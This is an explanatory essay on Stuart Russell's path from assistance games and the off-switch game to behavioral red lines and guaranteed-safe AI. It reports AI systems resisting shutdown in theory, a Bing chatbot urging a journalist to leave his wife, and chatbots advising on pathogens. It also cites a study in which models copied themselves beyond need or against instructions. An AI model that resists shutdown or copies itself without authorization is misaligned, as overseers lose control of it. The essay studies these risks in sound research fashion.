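# From uncertainty about human objectives to red lines and guaranteed-safe AI

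## What was the bet on machines that are unsure what people want?

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. In the 2010s he and several Berkeley colleagues proposed a way to keep AI systems under human control however capable they became. Engineers would build machines solely to serve human preferences, rather than to pursue a goal the engineers had specified. The machines would start out unsure what those preferences were and learn about them from what people do. After large language models arrived, Russell and some of his co-authors began to press for measures that seem quite different. They wanted a short list of things no AI system may ever do, proof of compliance before release, and a research programme called "guaranteed safe AI". Whether these newer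 demands replace the older idea or grow out of it depends on what the older idea promised and under what conditions.

### The standard model and King Midas

AI researchers have mostly taken intelligence to mean the ability to choose actions that one can expect to achieve one's objectives. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the resulting engineering practice the "standard model", in which people specify an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route planner receives a cost function and looks for the path that minimizes it. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, receives a reward function (a rule that scores what happens) and learns the policy, or way of choosing actions, that collects the most reward over time. Control theory, operations research, statistics and much of economics work the same way, so Russell's criticism applies to them too.

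The criticism is that people are bad at writing objectives down. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, got exactly that, and starved. Russell and Norvig's textbook gives the example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again repeatedly. Russell often uses the real-life example of social media recommendation algorithms, which he argues learn to make users more predictable because that brings more clicks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* cites a magazine article Russell co-wrote as the source for this claim, so it is better treated as a plausible mechanism than as a measured effect.

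A wrong objective is more dangerous in a more capable machine. The owner of a weak machine can notice the mistake and reset the machine, but one capable enough to foresee the reset has a reason to prevent it, because being switched off would stop it from achieving almost any objective. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, credits this argument to Steve Omohundro, who made it in 2008. The machine needs no survival instinct to resist, since even a robot that only has to fetch coffee must stay on to do so.

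### Three principles

Russell set out his alternative for general readers in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). It rests on three principles:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realize human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the outset the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What people do is the ultimate source of information about them.

"What people do" here includes requests, commands and permissions, as well as the things people leave undone. "Uncertain" is a technical term meaning that the machine has a probability distribution over the payoff functions the human might have, and updates it as evidence comes in. It doesn't imply that the machine feels doubt.

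Uncertainty about the objective was unusual in AI research. Since the 1980s researchers had worked with uncertainty about the state of the world and the effects of actions, but they nearly always took the objective as given. They had a good reason, because uncertainty about the objective makes no difference to a machine's behavior if no further evidence about it can ever arrive. A machine that puts equal odds on an action being worth +10 or −4 to its user may as well treat the action as worth +3, the average, and it then behaves exactly like a machine with a fixed objective. Russell points out that this equivalence no longer holds once the human can supply more evidence, because asking first or waiting then has a value it could never have for a machine with a fixed objective. His 2022 essay identifies this flow of information from people to the machine while it is running as the main difference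 between the two designs.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), including Russell, expressed the idea mathematically in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer the reward function behind someone's behavior. They saw two problems with simply using such a method in a household robot. First, a robot that watches its owner every morning might learn to want coffee for itself, when it ought to want the owner to have coffee. Second, an owner whose robot is watching should do more than make coffee efficiently. She should also show it where the backup supplies are and explain what to do if the pot is left on the hot plate.

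Their answer was a game in which two players share one payoff and only one of them can see what it is. Russell now calls games of this kind assistance games; cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, is the first formal version. It has these parts:

- a set *S* of states of the world;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a transition rule *T*, which gives the probability of each next state once both have acted;
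- a reward function *r*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), which depends on the state, on both players' actions and on a parameter *θ* that stands for what the human cares about;
- a prior *P*₀, which fixes how probable each combination of starting state and *θ* is;
- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and *θ* from the prior, and *θ* stays fixed from then on. Only the human observes *θ*, but both the human and the robot know the prior. At each step both see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and collect the same reward. The optimal solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards. Later work, such as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), keeps this definition with small changes.

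Because the human and the robot share the same payoff, and teaching and learning both increase it, nobody has to program the human to teach or the robot to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's current probabilities for *θ*, so the robot needs to remember surprisingly little. This makes the game exponentially easier to solve than general cooperative games with hidden information, though it is still hard.

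An example from their paper shows why the human would teach the robot. She wants some mix of paperclips and staples, and a paperclip is worth *θ* to her and a staple 1 − *θ*. She goes first and can make two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

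A simulated navigation experiment then tested this with 500 randomly drawn reward parameters. The robot estimated the reward more accurately and performed better when demonstrations were chosen to be instructive than when they were chosen to score well. The "human" was an algorithm, so the result confirms the mathematics but is little evidence of how real people would teach. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) found the same teaching behavior in larger problems, again in computed solutions.

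The human's part of the solution is to teach. For the machine's part, Russell's article for general readers, *How to make AI that works, for us* in Science Focus, lists asking permission, accepting a shutdown and acting cautiously when guidance is unclear. Acting cautiously means leaving alone those parts of the world whose value to people the machine cannot yet estimate. Much of the approach's appeal was that these behaviors come out of the calculation instead of being written in as rules, and that in the model, a machine that solves the game better has no more reason to drop them than one that solves it badly.

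### The off-switch game

The case for control rests mainly on deference. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016; presented at a conference in 2017) models this behavior with a robot that has one available action, worth some amount *U* to the human. The robot does not know *U* and has only a probability distribution over it. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or press the switch.

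As an illustration (the numbers are not the paper's), suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A human who judges correctly permits the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting for her decision yields 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The extra 4 is the expected harm she prevents.

If the human errs one time in ten, in either direction, waiting for her yields 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 6.8, still well above the 4 from ignoring her. She would have to be wrong one time in three before the robot did as well by ignoring her. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, it no longer has a reason to defer. Acting yields 10, and waiting for the same human yields 9, because the only difference she can make is to veto the action by mistake.

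| Robot's choice | Unsure robot, faultless human | Unsure robot, human errs 1 in 10 | Robot certain of +10, human errs 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 8 | 6.8 | 9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. With a rational human, waiting beats the best alternative by either the expected gain from the cases where the action is good or the expected harm from the cases where it is bad, whichever is smaller. In the example these are 8 and 4, so the advantage is 4. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both kinds of case. A robot certain of *U* has no such advantage to offset human error, so waiting is optimal for it only if the human makes no mistakes.

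The theorem holds however confident the robot is, but the advantage of deferring shrinks as its confidence grows. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from *Human Compatible* in which a software assistant may book its owner an expensive hotel. If the value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere from −40 to 60, booking outright is worth 10 on average and proposing it first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the figures are 40 and 40.5, so proposing first is better by only half a point. That advantage would disappear if the assistant misheard her yes as a no, and her no as a yes, just over 1 percent of the time.

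Waiting is worthwhile because the human's choice carries information. If she pressed the switch on a coin toss, waiting in the first example would yield 2, half of what acting yields. "The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach. The paper models adults as "noisily rational". Such a human permits an action of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means more erratic choices, so she errs mostly when little is at stake. With *β* = 5 and the values above, she wrongly blocks the good action about 12 percent of the time but lets the bad one through only about 2 percent of the time, and waiting is worth roughly 7.

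Making every machine as unsure as possible would not solve the problem, because a robot with no idea what its user wants cannot pick a sensible action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that uncertainty beyond what the evidence warrants lowers the value the robot produces, and that the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. They take this to suggest that incentives for oversight will be harder to create as the machine's decisions grow more complex, which is awkward for a method meant to work at any level of capability.

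### "Provably beneficial", and on what assumptions

Proof was part of the plan from the beginning. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, reported that the Open Philanthropy Project had granted more than $5.5 million to Russell's new Center for Human-Compatible AI, whose aims included provably beneficial AI. In slides from January 2017 on the institute's site (Future of Life Institute, 2017), Russell wanted to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". The CIRL paper closes with the hope of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along".

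*Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* defines a robot as provably beneficial if the human's expected reward is higher with the robot available than without it, whatever her reward function is. Russell claims this for "some cases", under assumptions he calls "reasonable (if not strictly true)". By 2022 he was making the broader claim that a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to humans, given certain assumptions about the "support and bias" of its prior. He credits that result to the CIRL paper, although the theorems in the body of that paper are about how to compute solutions and how demonstrators should behave. In the earlier essay, he credits his version of the claim to the off-switch paper.

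The assumptions behind such a claim are easiest to see in the off-switch game. If the human never errs, a robot that waits for her cannot leave her worse off than having no robot, whatever the value of *U*, because she blocks any action that would harm her. But the robot reliably waits only if its prior gives some probability to the action being harmful. The support of a prior is the set of possibilities to which it gives any probability, and if the truth lies outside that set, no amount of evidence can lead the robot to it. A robot that is certain an action is worth +10, but expects the human to err occasionally, acts without waiting for her. If the action is actually worth −20, she is harmed. A biased prior, which includes the truth but gives it too little probability, is a less serious problem.

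The other assumptions are scattered through the papers and essays:

- The human acts at least roughly in line with her preferences, and the machine has a fair model of how she errs. A chess player who blunders did not want to lose, but a machine that took her for perfectly rational would have to conclude that she did.
- She has settled preferences and can act on them, even if she cannot spell them out. *θ* is static by definition. Russell lists changing preferences as an open problem, partly because a machine might mold people into being easier to satisfy.
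- There is one human. With several, someone has to decide how to weigh their interests against each other.
- The human and the robot coordinate. The optimal pair of policies is the best the two could do if they agreed on a strategy before play began, which real users and products do not do.
- She can see what matters. Earlier work on shutdown assumed that people know everything the AI system knows, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, point out; Russell is one of the authors.
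- Her decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about *U*. Otherwise, the off-switch paper concedes, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide.
- The machine really does maximize expected value and really does update its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and is certain that it will. Neth argues that this is implausibly strong, since exact updating is computationally intractable and a sophisticated agent would allow for its own failures.

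Several of these assumptions can be relaxed. Modelling the human as noisily rational already drops the demand for perfect judgment, and Russell cites extensions to several people and to people who do not know their own preferences. The last assumption is different because it concerns how engineers build the machine. They have to construct a system that represents a probability distribution over human objectives and uses it to choose actions. Russell's 2022 list of open problems began with rebuilding search, planning, reinforcement learning and the rest of the field without assuming a known objective. He also thought it likely that AI would move back from deep learning towards systems made of modular, well-defined parts over the coming decade, though he admitted that many disagreed. A design with an explicit prior over objectives would have suited such systems well.

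### Language models and human feedback

The systems that came to dominate took a different approach. A large language model is a very large neural network that engineers train to predict the next word in human-written text. Developers then adjust it, commonly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the basic loop, which predates its use on chatbots. People look at pairs of samples of the system's behavior and pick the one they prefer from each pair. A learning algorithm fits a reward function to their picks, and further training pushes the system towards behavior that scores well on that function. For a language model, the samples are answers to a prompt.

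RLHF, like the assistance game, treats human choices as evidence about a reward. But it trains the model to maximize the fitted reward, and the evidence comes from raters' comparisons during training, whereas Russell wanted the machine to get evidence from its user while it works. The procedure does not require the finished model to have an explicit probability distribution over what its user wants. Language models did not follow the Berkeley design. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) describes them as systems that companies train to imitate human behavior.

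## What changed for its proponents when large language models arrived?

Russell gave his fullest response to large language models in testimony for a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on how to regulate AI, held on July 25, 2023, about eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, he argued that nobody understands how these models work inside, that the available ways of making them behave are unreliable, and that the law should therefore start with a few basic requirements. Assistance games, his main proposal of the previous decade, appear only in part of one bullet point and a footnote.

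### From opacity to basic requirements

Russell wrote that for most of its history, AI was like other kinds of engineering. People designed the components, understood them mathematically, and could usually tell in advance whether a change would help. Deep learning, by contrast, makes quintillions of small adjustments to the numbers in a neural network (the ChatGPT model had 175 billion such numbers, by his count) until the network does well on a vast body of data. Engineers can inspect every one of those numbers and still not know how the model produces an answer. Hundreds of research papers had tried to find out, he noted, without success.

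Without that understanding, a regulator has to rely on tests, which can mislead. Russell's best example comes from a study he co-authored on Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player can beat them with an unusual but legal style of play that would cause a human opponent no trouble. In one such match-up, described in Russell's May 2023 slides *Safe AI*, the human was rated about 2,300 and the program about 5,200, and the program also had a nine-stone head start. Tests of a chatbot are likely to miss more, because it meets far more varied situations than a program playing on a small board with fixed rules.

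Russell also argued that a model that learns by imitating human writing may pick up the writers' goals, such as winning an argument or finding a spouse, and may then pursue them for itself instead of on a user's behalf. His example was a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine that wrote pages urging a journalist to leave his wife. The transcript is weak evidence, since a model that was only continuing a romantic story might produce the same text, and nobody could inspect the model's workings to check. The CIRL paper had already warned in 2016 that a robot that watched its owner might come to want coffee for itself, and the May 2023 slides again use drinking coffee as an example of a human goal that a machine should not copy. The slides add that even goals people share, such as limiting climate change, could be very bad ones for a machine to pursue.

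Developers had methods for improving a model after its basic training, including RLHF and constitutional AI, in which the model criticizes and ranks its own possible answers according to written principles. Russell granted that RLHF makes harmful answers rarer. But in the full text of his testimony, which his Berkeley center, CHAI, published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he calls such methods "highly porous" and, comparing them to nuclear reactors, writes that "they leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". His most alarming evidence was an experiment with students at MIT. Within an hour, chatbots had suggested four potential pandemic pathogens, explained how to generate them from synthetic DNA, and named suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders. The passage he quotes does not establish that anyone could have made a pathogen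 from this advice, but it does show that RLHF had not stopped the models from giving it.

He then discussed how governments regulate other risky products, listing nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches. In each case the provider must show that the product meets specified safety criteria before selling it. "If that's not possible, so be it," he wrote.

The difficulty in applying this to AI is choosing the criteria. A law could prohibit the systems that threaten human survival, but nobody knows how to define those systems or identify their precursors. A law could instead require developers to follow an approved design with known safety properties, as with standard nuclear power plants, but AI has no such design. Russell thought governments could set basic requirements for every system, for instance that it must not copy itself or break into other computers. A provider whose system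 violated a requirement would have to withdraw it from the market at once and might face a fine.

Russell acknowledged that a system could meet all of these requirements and still do great harm, calling them "necessary but not sufficient conditions for safety". He thought they were valuable partly because they would make developers fund research on prediction and control, since a company has to be able to predict and control its systems to prevent particular behaviors. In his view, the voluntary commitments that major AI companies had announced four days before the hearing gave them no comparable reason to fund this research. The companies had named several kinds of unacceptable behavior but promised only to "give significant attention" to them.

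This part of the argument is weaker than the rest. A company could respond to the rules by training its model not to show the listed behaviors, using the same unreliable methods, and hope that no violation is discovered. Whether the rules would produce the research Russell wanted depends on whether a company can satisfy the regulator by having no violations so far or must prove beforehand that its model will comply. The testimony's discussion of other industries supports requiring proof beforehand, but the penalty it specifies applies after a violation.

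### Four research threads and a footnote

Russell wanted the law to buy time for research, and he named four threads of work on systems that are safe by design:

- methods for learning human preferences, among them RLHF, constitutional AI and assistance games;
- formal oracles, which can only reason in ways that are provably sound;
- well-founded AI, which engineers assemble from parts with well-defined meanings, so that they can derive the properties of the whole;
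- formal methods, the established field of computer science concerned with proving that programs are correct, which then had little overlap with AI research.

Only the first of these is about finding out what people want. RLHF is also an odd inclusion among approaches to safety by design, since Russell had dismissed it a few pages earlier as a leaky way of improving safety after the fact.

Footnote 43 partly explains this. In it Russell presents assistance games as a general theory of how to build provably safe and beneficial AI, and counts RLHF as a special case. He gives no derivation, but one can see roughly how it would go. If the human in an assistance game can only compare pairs of outputs, and her part ends before the machine starts work, the game looks much like RLHF. But these restrictions also remove the property that made assistance games attractive. The machine no longer has a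 reason to defer to the human, because it gets no further evidence about the objective once training is over.

Russell adds in the footnote that the technology is "far from sufficiently well developed" to serve as a template that the law could require. Seven years after the CIRL paper, this was a considerable admission from the approach's best-known advocate. He proposed starting with basic requirements partly because no approved design existed, and assistance games were one candidate for that design. He expected that researchers would eventually develop provably safe and beneficial forms of AI, and that governments could then make them compulsory. Until then, he wrote, only regulation and a culture of safety could prevent serious harm.

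Russell did not expect companies to wait. He saw no obvious way to fix the problems that come from imitating people, short of giving up on language models as a route to general-purpose AI, and investors were putting billions of dollars a month into that route. He cited a count by the investor Ian Hogarth that found eight organizations had raised $20 billion in the first three months of 2023 to build general-purpose AI. That was about ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation for the same period. A profile in TIME reports that rapid advances had made Russell more pessimistic, and that what mattered to him was whether general-purpose AI or a way to make it safe would come first. Since general-purpose AI might come first, he could not rely only on a safe design that was still unfinished.

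None of the four threads would stop people who deliberately run unsafe systems. Russell suggested addressing that problem with computer hardware that runs software only if it comes with a proof of safety.

### What the models could not do in 2023

The testimony also describes the limits of language models in mid-2023. They had no memory apart from the text in front of them. They could not think for longer about a harder question, because the input passed through a fixed number of layers, which made complex planning difficult. They still got multi-digit addition wrong despite millions of examples in their training data. Russell doubted that more data and computing power would by themselves lead to general-purpose AI, and he listed three missing breakthroughs: a consistent internal model of the world, a cumulative way of learning and discovering, and the ability to plan over long periods. He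 had already mentioned cumulative concepts and long-term decisions as unsolved in an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), so this part of his view predates ChatGPT.

Developers have since got around several of these limits. They now train models to write out their reasoning at length before answering. Each new word takes another pass through the network, so a model can do more computation on a harder problem by writing more. Developers also give models tools for running programs and keeping notes, and the resulting systems can do programming work that would take a person many hours. Whether these are the breakthroughs Russell had in mind depends partly on what counts as a breakthrough.

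Russell had allowed that he might be wrong about the pace. His testimony recalls that Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In July 2024 Russell still thought language models might be a detour. By February 2026, as The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026) reports, he was telling a conference in Paris that AI systems' growing capabilities, behavior and test performance should prompt policymakers to act. The case for basic requirements had always rested on the fact that nobody understands the models, which matters more as they become more capable.

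### From a keynote on uncertainty to Bletchley

Some of the turn was under way before ChatGPT. Its technical side took shape in May 2024, when *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined a family of approaches under that name. Russell is one of the paper's core authors. The paper lists seven research agendas as central examples, and four of them, including "Russell (2022)", had appeared by the middle of 2022.

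In March 2022, Russell gave a keynote at a conference on user interfaces under the same title as his earlier essay, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. In the abstract, he argues that Turing was right to worry about losing control of machines but wrong to think that doom is inevitable, and that people need to develop a new kind of AI that is provably beneficial. The Helsinki research institute HIIT published an interview with him for the occasion, *To benefit humans, the best AI is a ‘naive’ AI* (2022). In it, he described such a machine, built on his three principles, and added that AI systems will never fully understand what everyone wants and will always have to work under uncertainty.

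So a keynote about objective uncertainty is a central example of guaranteed safe AI in the 2024 paper. In the interview Russell doesn't mention a safety specification or a verifier, two of the three components that Dalrymple and colleagues require. The keynote and the paper clearly share the aim of proving something about an AI system's effects, but what is to be proved has changed. In Russell's slides from September 2020, which TU Wien hosts, the off-switch argument ends with the words "Theorem: Robot is provably beneficial". After he spoke at Oxford in February 2025, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* (2025) explained provably beneficial AI as systems whose actions people can bound and control "using mathematical guarantees". That wording is the institute's, and Russell might not put it that way, but it would also describe guaranteed safe AI, and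 it leaves out uncertainty about objectives.

In early October 2022, several weeks before ChatGPT came out, 51 people met in Berkeley for a workshop on "provably safe and beneficial AI", funded by the National Science Foundation. According to CHAI's *Progress Report*, the aim was a research agenda for verifiable, well-founded systems, and the participants included specialists in programming languages and formal methods. Russell also received a senior fellowship that year from AI2050, a program of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. AI2050's *Community Perspective* reports that he planned to work with two Berkeley colleagues, Alvin Cheung and Sanjit Seshia. Seshia later became another core author of the 2024 paper. AI2050's *Fellows Community* presents the project as a safer and more controllable "alternative bet to modern deep learning" that combines formal verification with probabilistic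 programming, a way of writing models of uncertain situations as computer programs.

Russell still held the older idea. In an interview that same autumn, available on the digital magazine site Pocketmags, he described the machine's uncertainty about human objectives as permanent. His interest in well-founded systems and formal proof therefore predates ChatGPT, and he pursued it alongside the older idea. The demand that the law forbid particular behaviors and that developers show compliance seems to have come later.

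In March 2023 Russell signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt in AI development. According to the World Economic Forum's video interview *Understanding AI Development*, the letter had over 1,000 signatories, and he signed it to give regulation time to catch up. His slides from May 2023 present the three principles of the assistance game alongside well-founded AI and hardware that runs only certified software, but they do not list forbidden behaviors. His Senate testimony followed in July.

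In November 2023, the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In the acknowledgements of the 2024 paper, four of its authors thank the UK AI Safety Institute for hosting the event: Russell; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; and David Dalrymple, who was then at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. They write that at Bletchley they "obtained common knowledge of their AI safety agendas' similarities", which they call "a key causal factor in this paper's creation". On this account, guaranteed safe AI began as a common name for several existing research programs, which fits the dates of the seven agendas. If so, the paper is also weak evidence of how any one author changed his mind, because its definition had to be broad enough to cover every author's agenda.

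A month after the summit, Russell submitted a second text to the Senate, for a forum on AI risk. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) reduces his earlier proposals for regulation to one principle, that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that a system is safe before they release it. Since "safe" is still too general and ill-defined to be a legal requirement, he asks at minimum for proofs that systems will not show certain obviously unacceptable behaviors, which he now calls "red lines". This fixes the weakness in the July version, because a clean record so far would not satisfy a rule that requires proof in advance.

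### "Make safe AI"

By July 2024 Russell had a slogan for his position, *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI*, which had already been the title of a London Futurists podcast episode. Speaking to other safety researchers that month, he called the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap. He said it implies that AI systems simply arrive and researchers then have to tame them, as if an alien spaceship had landed and someone had to make its contents safe for humanity. He thought that was hopeless, and that researchers should instead build systems that are safe because of how they are constructed. If they did this properly, he said, they wouldn't have to do any testing.

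The paper he had co-authored two months earlier is more cautious. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio of methods, including ones that need few resources, such as tests. They also suggest monitoring a system while it runs, in case its model of the world is wrong.

The slogan is also a reply to an objection from industry. According to Russell, companies argue that they cannot make high-confidence statements about the safety of their systems, and that China will take over the world if the law demands such statements. He replied that this is the companies' problem, because they chose a technology that nobody can make such statements about. He compared them to an aviation industry that bred larger and larger birds instead of building airplanes. The Federal Aviation Administration refuses to certify the birds because in tests they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, so the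 breeders lobby Congress to get rid of the rules.

As the story illustrates, a regulator need not lower a standard just because one technology can't meet it. But the bird breeders could have switched to airplanes, and AI companies have no equivalent yet. Russell proposed assistance games, with well-founded AI and formal oracles as "complementary" directions, but he conceded that he could not yet tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy one of his systems. Until an alternative is ready, requiring proof could amount to a ban on the most capable systems.

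Russell was prepared for that outcome, though he hoped to soften it. He said that if the world ever had to choose between shutting AI down and "driving off the cliff", formal oracles might offer a third option. He thought they would be reasonably easy to prove safe, and companies could still use them to design safer cars and better medicines.

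## What is a behavioral red line, and how is it meant to work?

A behavioral red line is an action that an AI system must never take, whatever a user asks. A use red line prohibits people from using AI in certain ways. *AI red lines*, a March 2025 World Economic Forum article by Russell and eight other members of a council on the future of AI, illustrates the difference with surveillance. The European Union's AI Act sets a use red line by restricting how people may use AI tools for video surveillance. A rule that an AI agent may not spy on anyone through a webcam, even to fulfill a legitimate request, is a behavioral red line.

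A ban on a use of AI works mainly by deterring people with the prospect of a fine or prison sentence after a violation. Nobody can fine an AI system, so a behavioral red line has to bind the people who build it, and it can do so before they release the system. Some harms call for both kinds of rule. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a September 2025 article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of impersonation. A use red line forbids people to make an AI system mimic someone, and a behavioral red line forbids the system to claim to be human.

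Existing prohibitions on AI mostly concern how people use it, so enforcement has to wait until someone has done harm. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, compared the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union, and found that prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

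### Why the law would not simply require safety

Russell asks for a few prohibitions because he thinks nobody can define safety as a whole well enough for a statute. In his July 2024 talk, he said that what counts as safe depends on context and culture, so the line between safe and unsafe behavior is very fuzzy. Instructions for opening a lock without a key could help either a burglar or someone locked out of her own house. A regulator could not list in advance every request a chatbot must refuse, and a developer who wanted to prove its system safe would have no exact statement to prove.

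Some behavior is far enough from the grey area between acceptable and unacceptable that people can agree about it and describe it fairly exactly. Russell's examples in the talk were AI systems that copy themselves without permission, break into other computers, or advise terrorists on biological weapons. The OECD article explains how regulators could turn such an example into a rule. They would describe what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then use case studies to shrink the grey area until little ambiguity remains.

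Because people cannot write down what they want, Russell earlier proposed a machine that keeps learning it from them. A red line requires people to write down only a few things they are sure they do not want.

### Three properties and nine candidates

In the Forum article, Russell and his co-authors say that a red line should ideally have three properties:

- **Clarity.** The prohibited behavior is well defined and measurable.
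- **Obvious unacceptability.** A violation does severe harm and plainly breaks society's norms.
- **Universality.** The line applies in the same way across contexts, places and times.

In his talk the year before, Russell had also wanted red lines to be clear enough for software to detect violations automatically, and politically defensible, since he expected companies to spend billions on lobbying and public relations against them. A line is easier to defend politically if it bans something obviously unacceptable, such as breaking into other people's computers, because a company would find it awkward to campaign for its product to be allowed to do that.

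The article lists nine candidates. AI systems must not:

- copy themselves autonomously;
- break into computer systems;
- advise on weapons of mass destruction;
- physically attack people, except possibly in authorized military uses that comply with the laws of war;
- pass themselves off as human;
- defame real people;
- carry out unauthorized surveillance;
- give private information to third parties without authorization, unless the law requires it;
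- discriminate, whether deliberately or not.

Russell and his co-authors stress that they do not advocate putting all of these into regulations, and they admit that some lack one or more of the three properties. Discrimination is an example, because the groups the law protects vary from country to country. The table gives rough scores for three of the others.

| Candidate | Clarity | Obvious unacceptability | Universality |
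|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Good, if the rule settles whose permission counts | High for copies that escape control, low for routine copying | Good |
| Advice on weapons of mass destruction | Poor | High | Fairly good |
| Defamation | Poor | Mixed | Poor |

Self-replication scores best because copying consists of concrete steps that engineers can log, such as moving files to another machine and starting a program there. But the rule is harder to word than it looks, because running more copies can be a normal way to do a job. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 language models as operators of computing services. In one setting, a model had to keep an online service's response time below 50 milliseconds as traffic rose. Nobody told it to copy itself, but more copies could handle the load. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet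 4 each copied themselves in all ten of their trials. The Qwen model made 66 copies in total, exceeding what the job required in every trial. Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 in total and never exceeded what the job required.

Both models would violate a ban on all autonomous copying, although only the Qwen model did anything that a service operator would mind. Russell's July 2024 wording avoids this problem by covering only copying "without permission", but someone then has to decide what counts as permission. In other trials, Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave the models a task that conflicted with an instruction not to use up the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, while Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in every trial. Whether Claude Sonnet 4's copies were unauthorized depends on which instruction should have taken priority.

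*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets a much higher threshold. An agent crosses its red line only if it copies itself without authorization and this causes widespread, critical disruption to digital infrastructure. Infrastructure engineers and security specialists would have to help make the final judgment, so detection could not be fully automatic.

Advice on weapons of mass destruction is as obviously unacceptable as anything on the list, but it is difficult to define. As Russell and his co-authors point out, what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. A page about growing bacteria is ordinary coursework for a biology student and may be useless to a malicious novice, while a trained specialist might need only one missing detail. The system can usually judge intent and knowledge only from the conversation. Proposed rules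 therefore rely on terms that themselves need defining. The OECD article, for instance, would forbid "detailed, actionable assistance" to an "unauthorised user".

Defamation has problems with all three properties. Whether a damaging statement is defamatory depends partly on whether it is false, so a detector would need the facts about the person as well as the system's output. The law has grey areas and differs between jurisdictions, as the Forum article concedes, so the same sentence could cross the line in one country but not in another. Much defamation is also far less harmful than a serious cyberattack. Russell included defamation in his first short list, in December 2023, along with self-replication, breaking into computers and disclosing classified information. His July 2024 examples included biological weapons but not defamation.

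### The Beijing statement

A group of scientists had agreed on a list aimed more squarely at catastrophe a year before the Forum article. On March 10 and 11, 2024, researchers from China and the West met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organizers' account, names Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, among those who called for red lines. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Russell as a signatory too. Their statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), contains five lines:

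- **Replication or improvement.** No system should be capable of copying or improving itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Building new systems of similar or greater ability counts too.
- **Power seeking.** No system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or breach the treaties against biological and chemical weapons.
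- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
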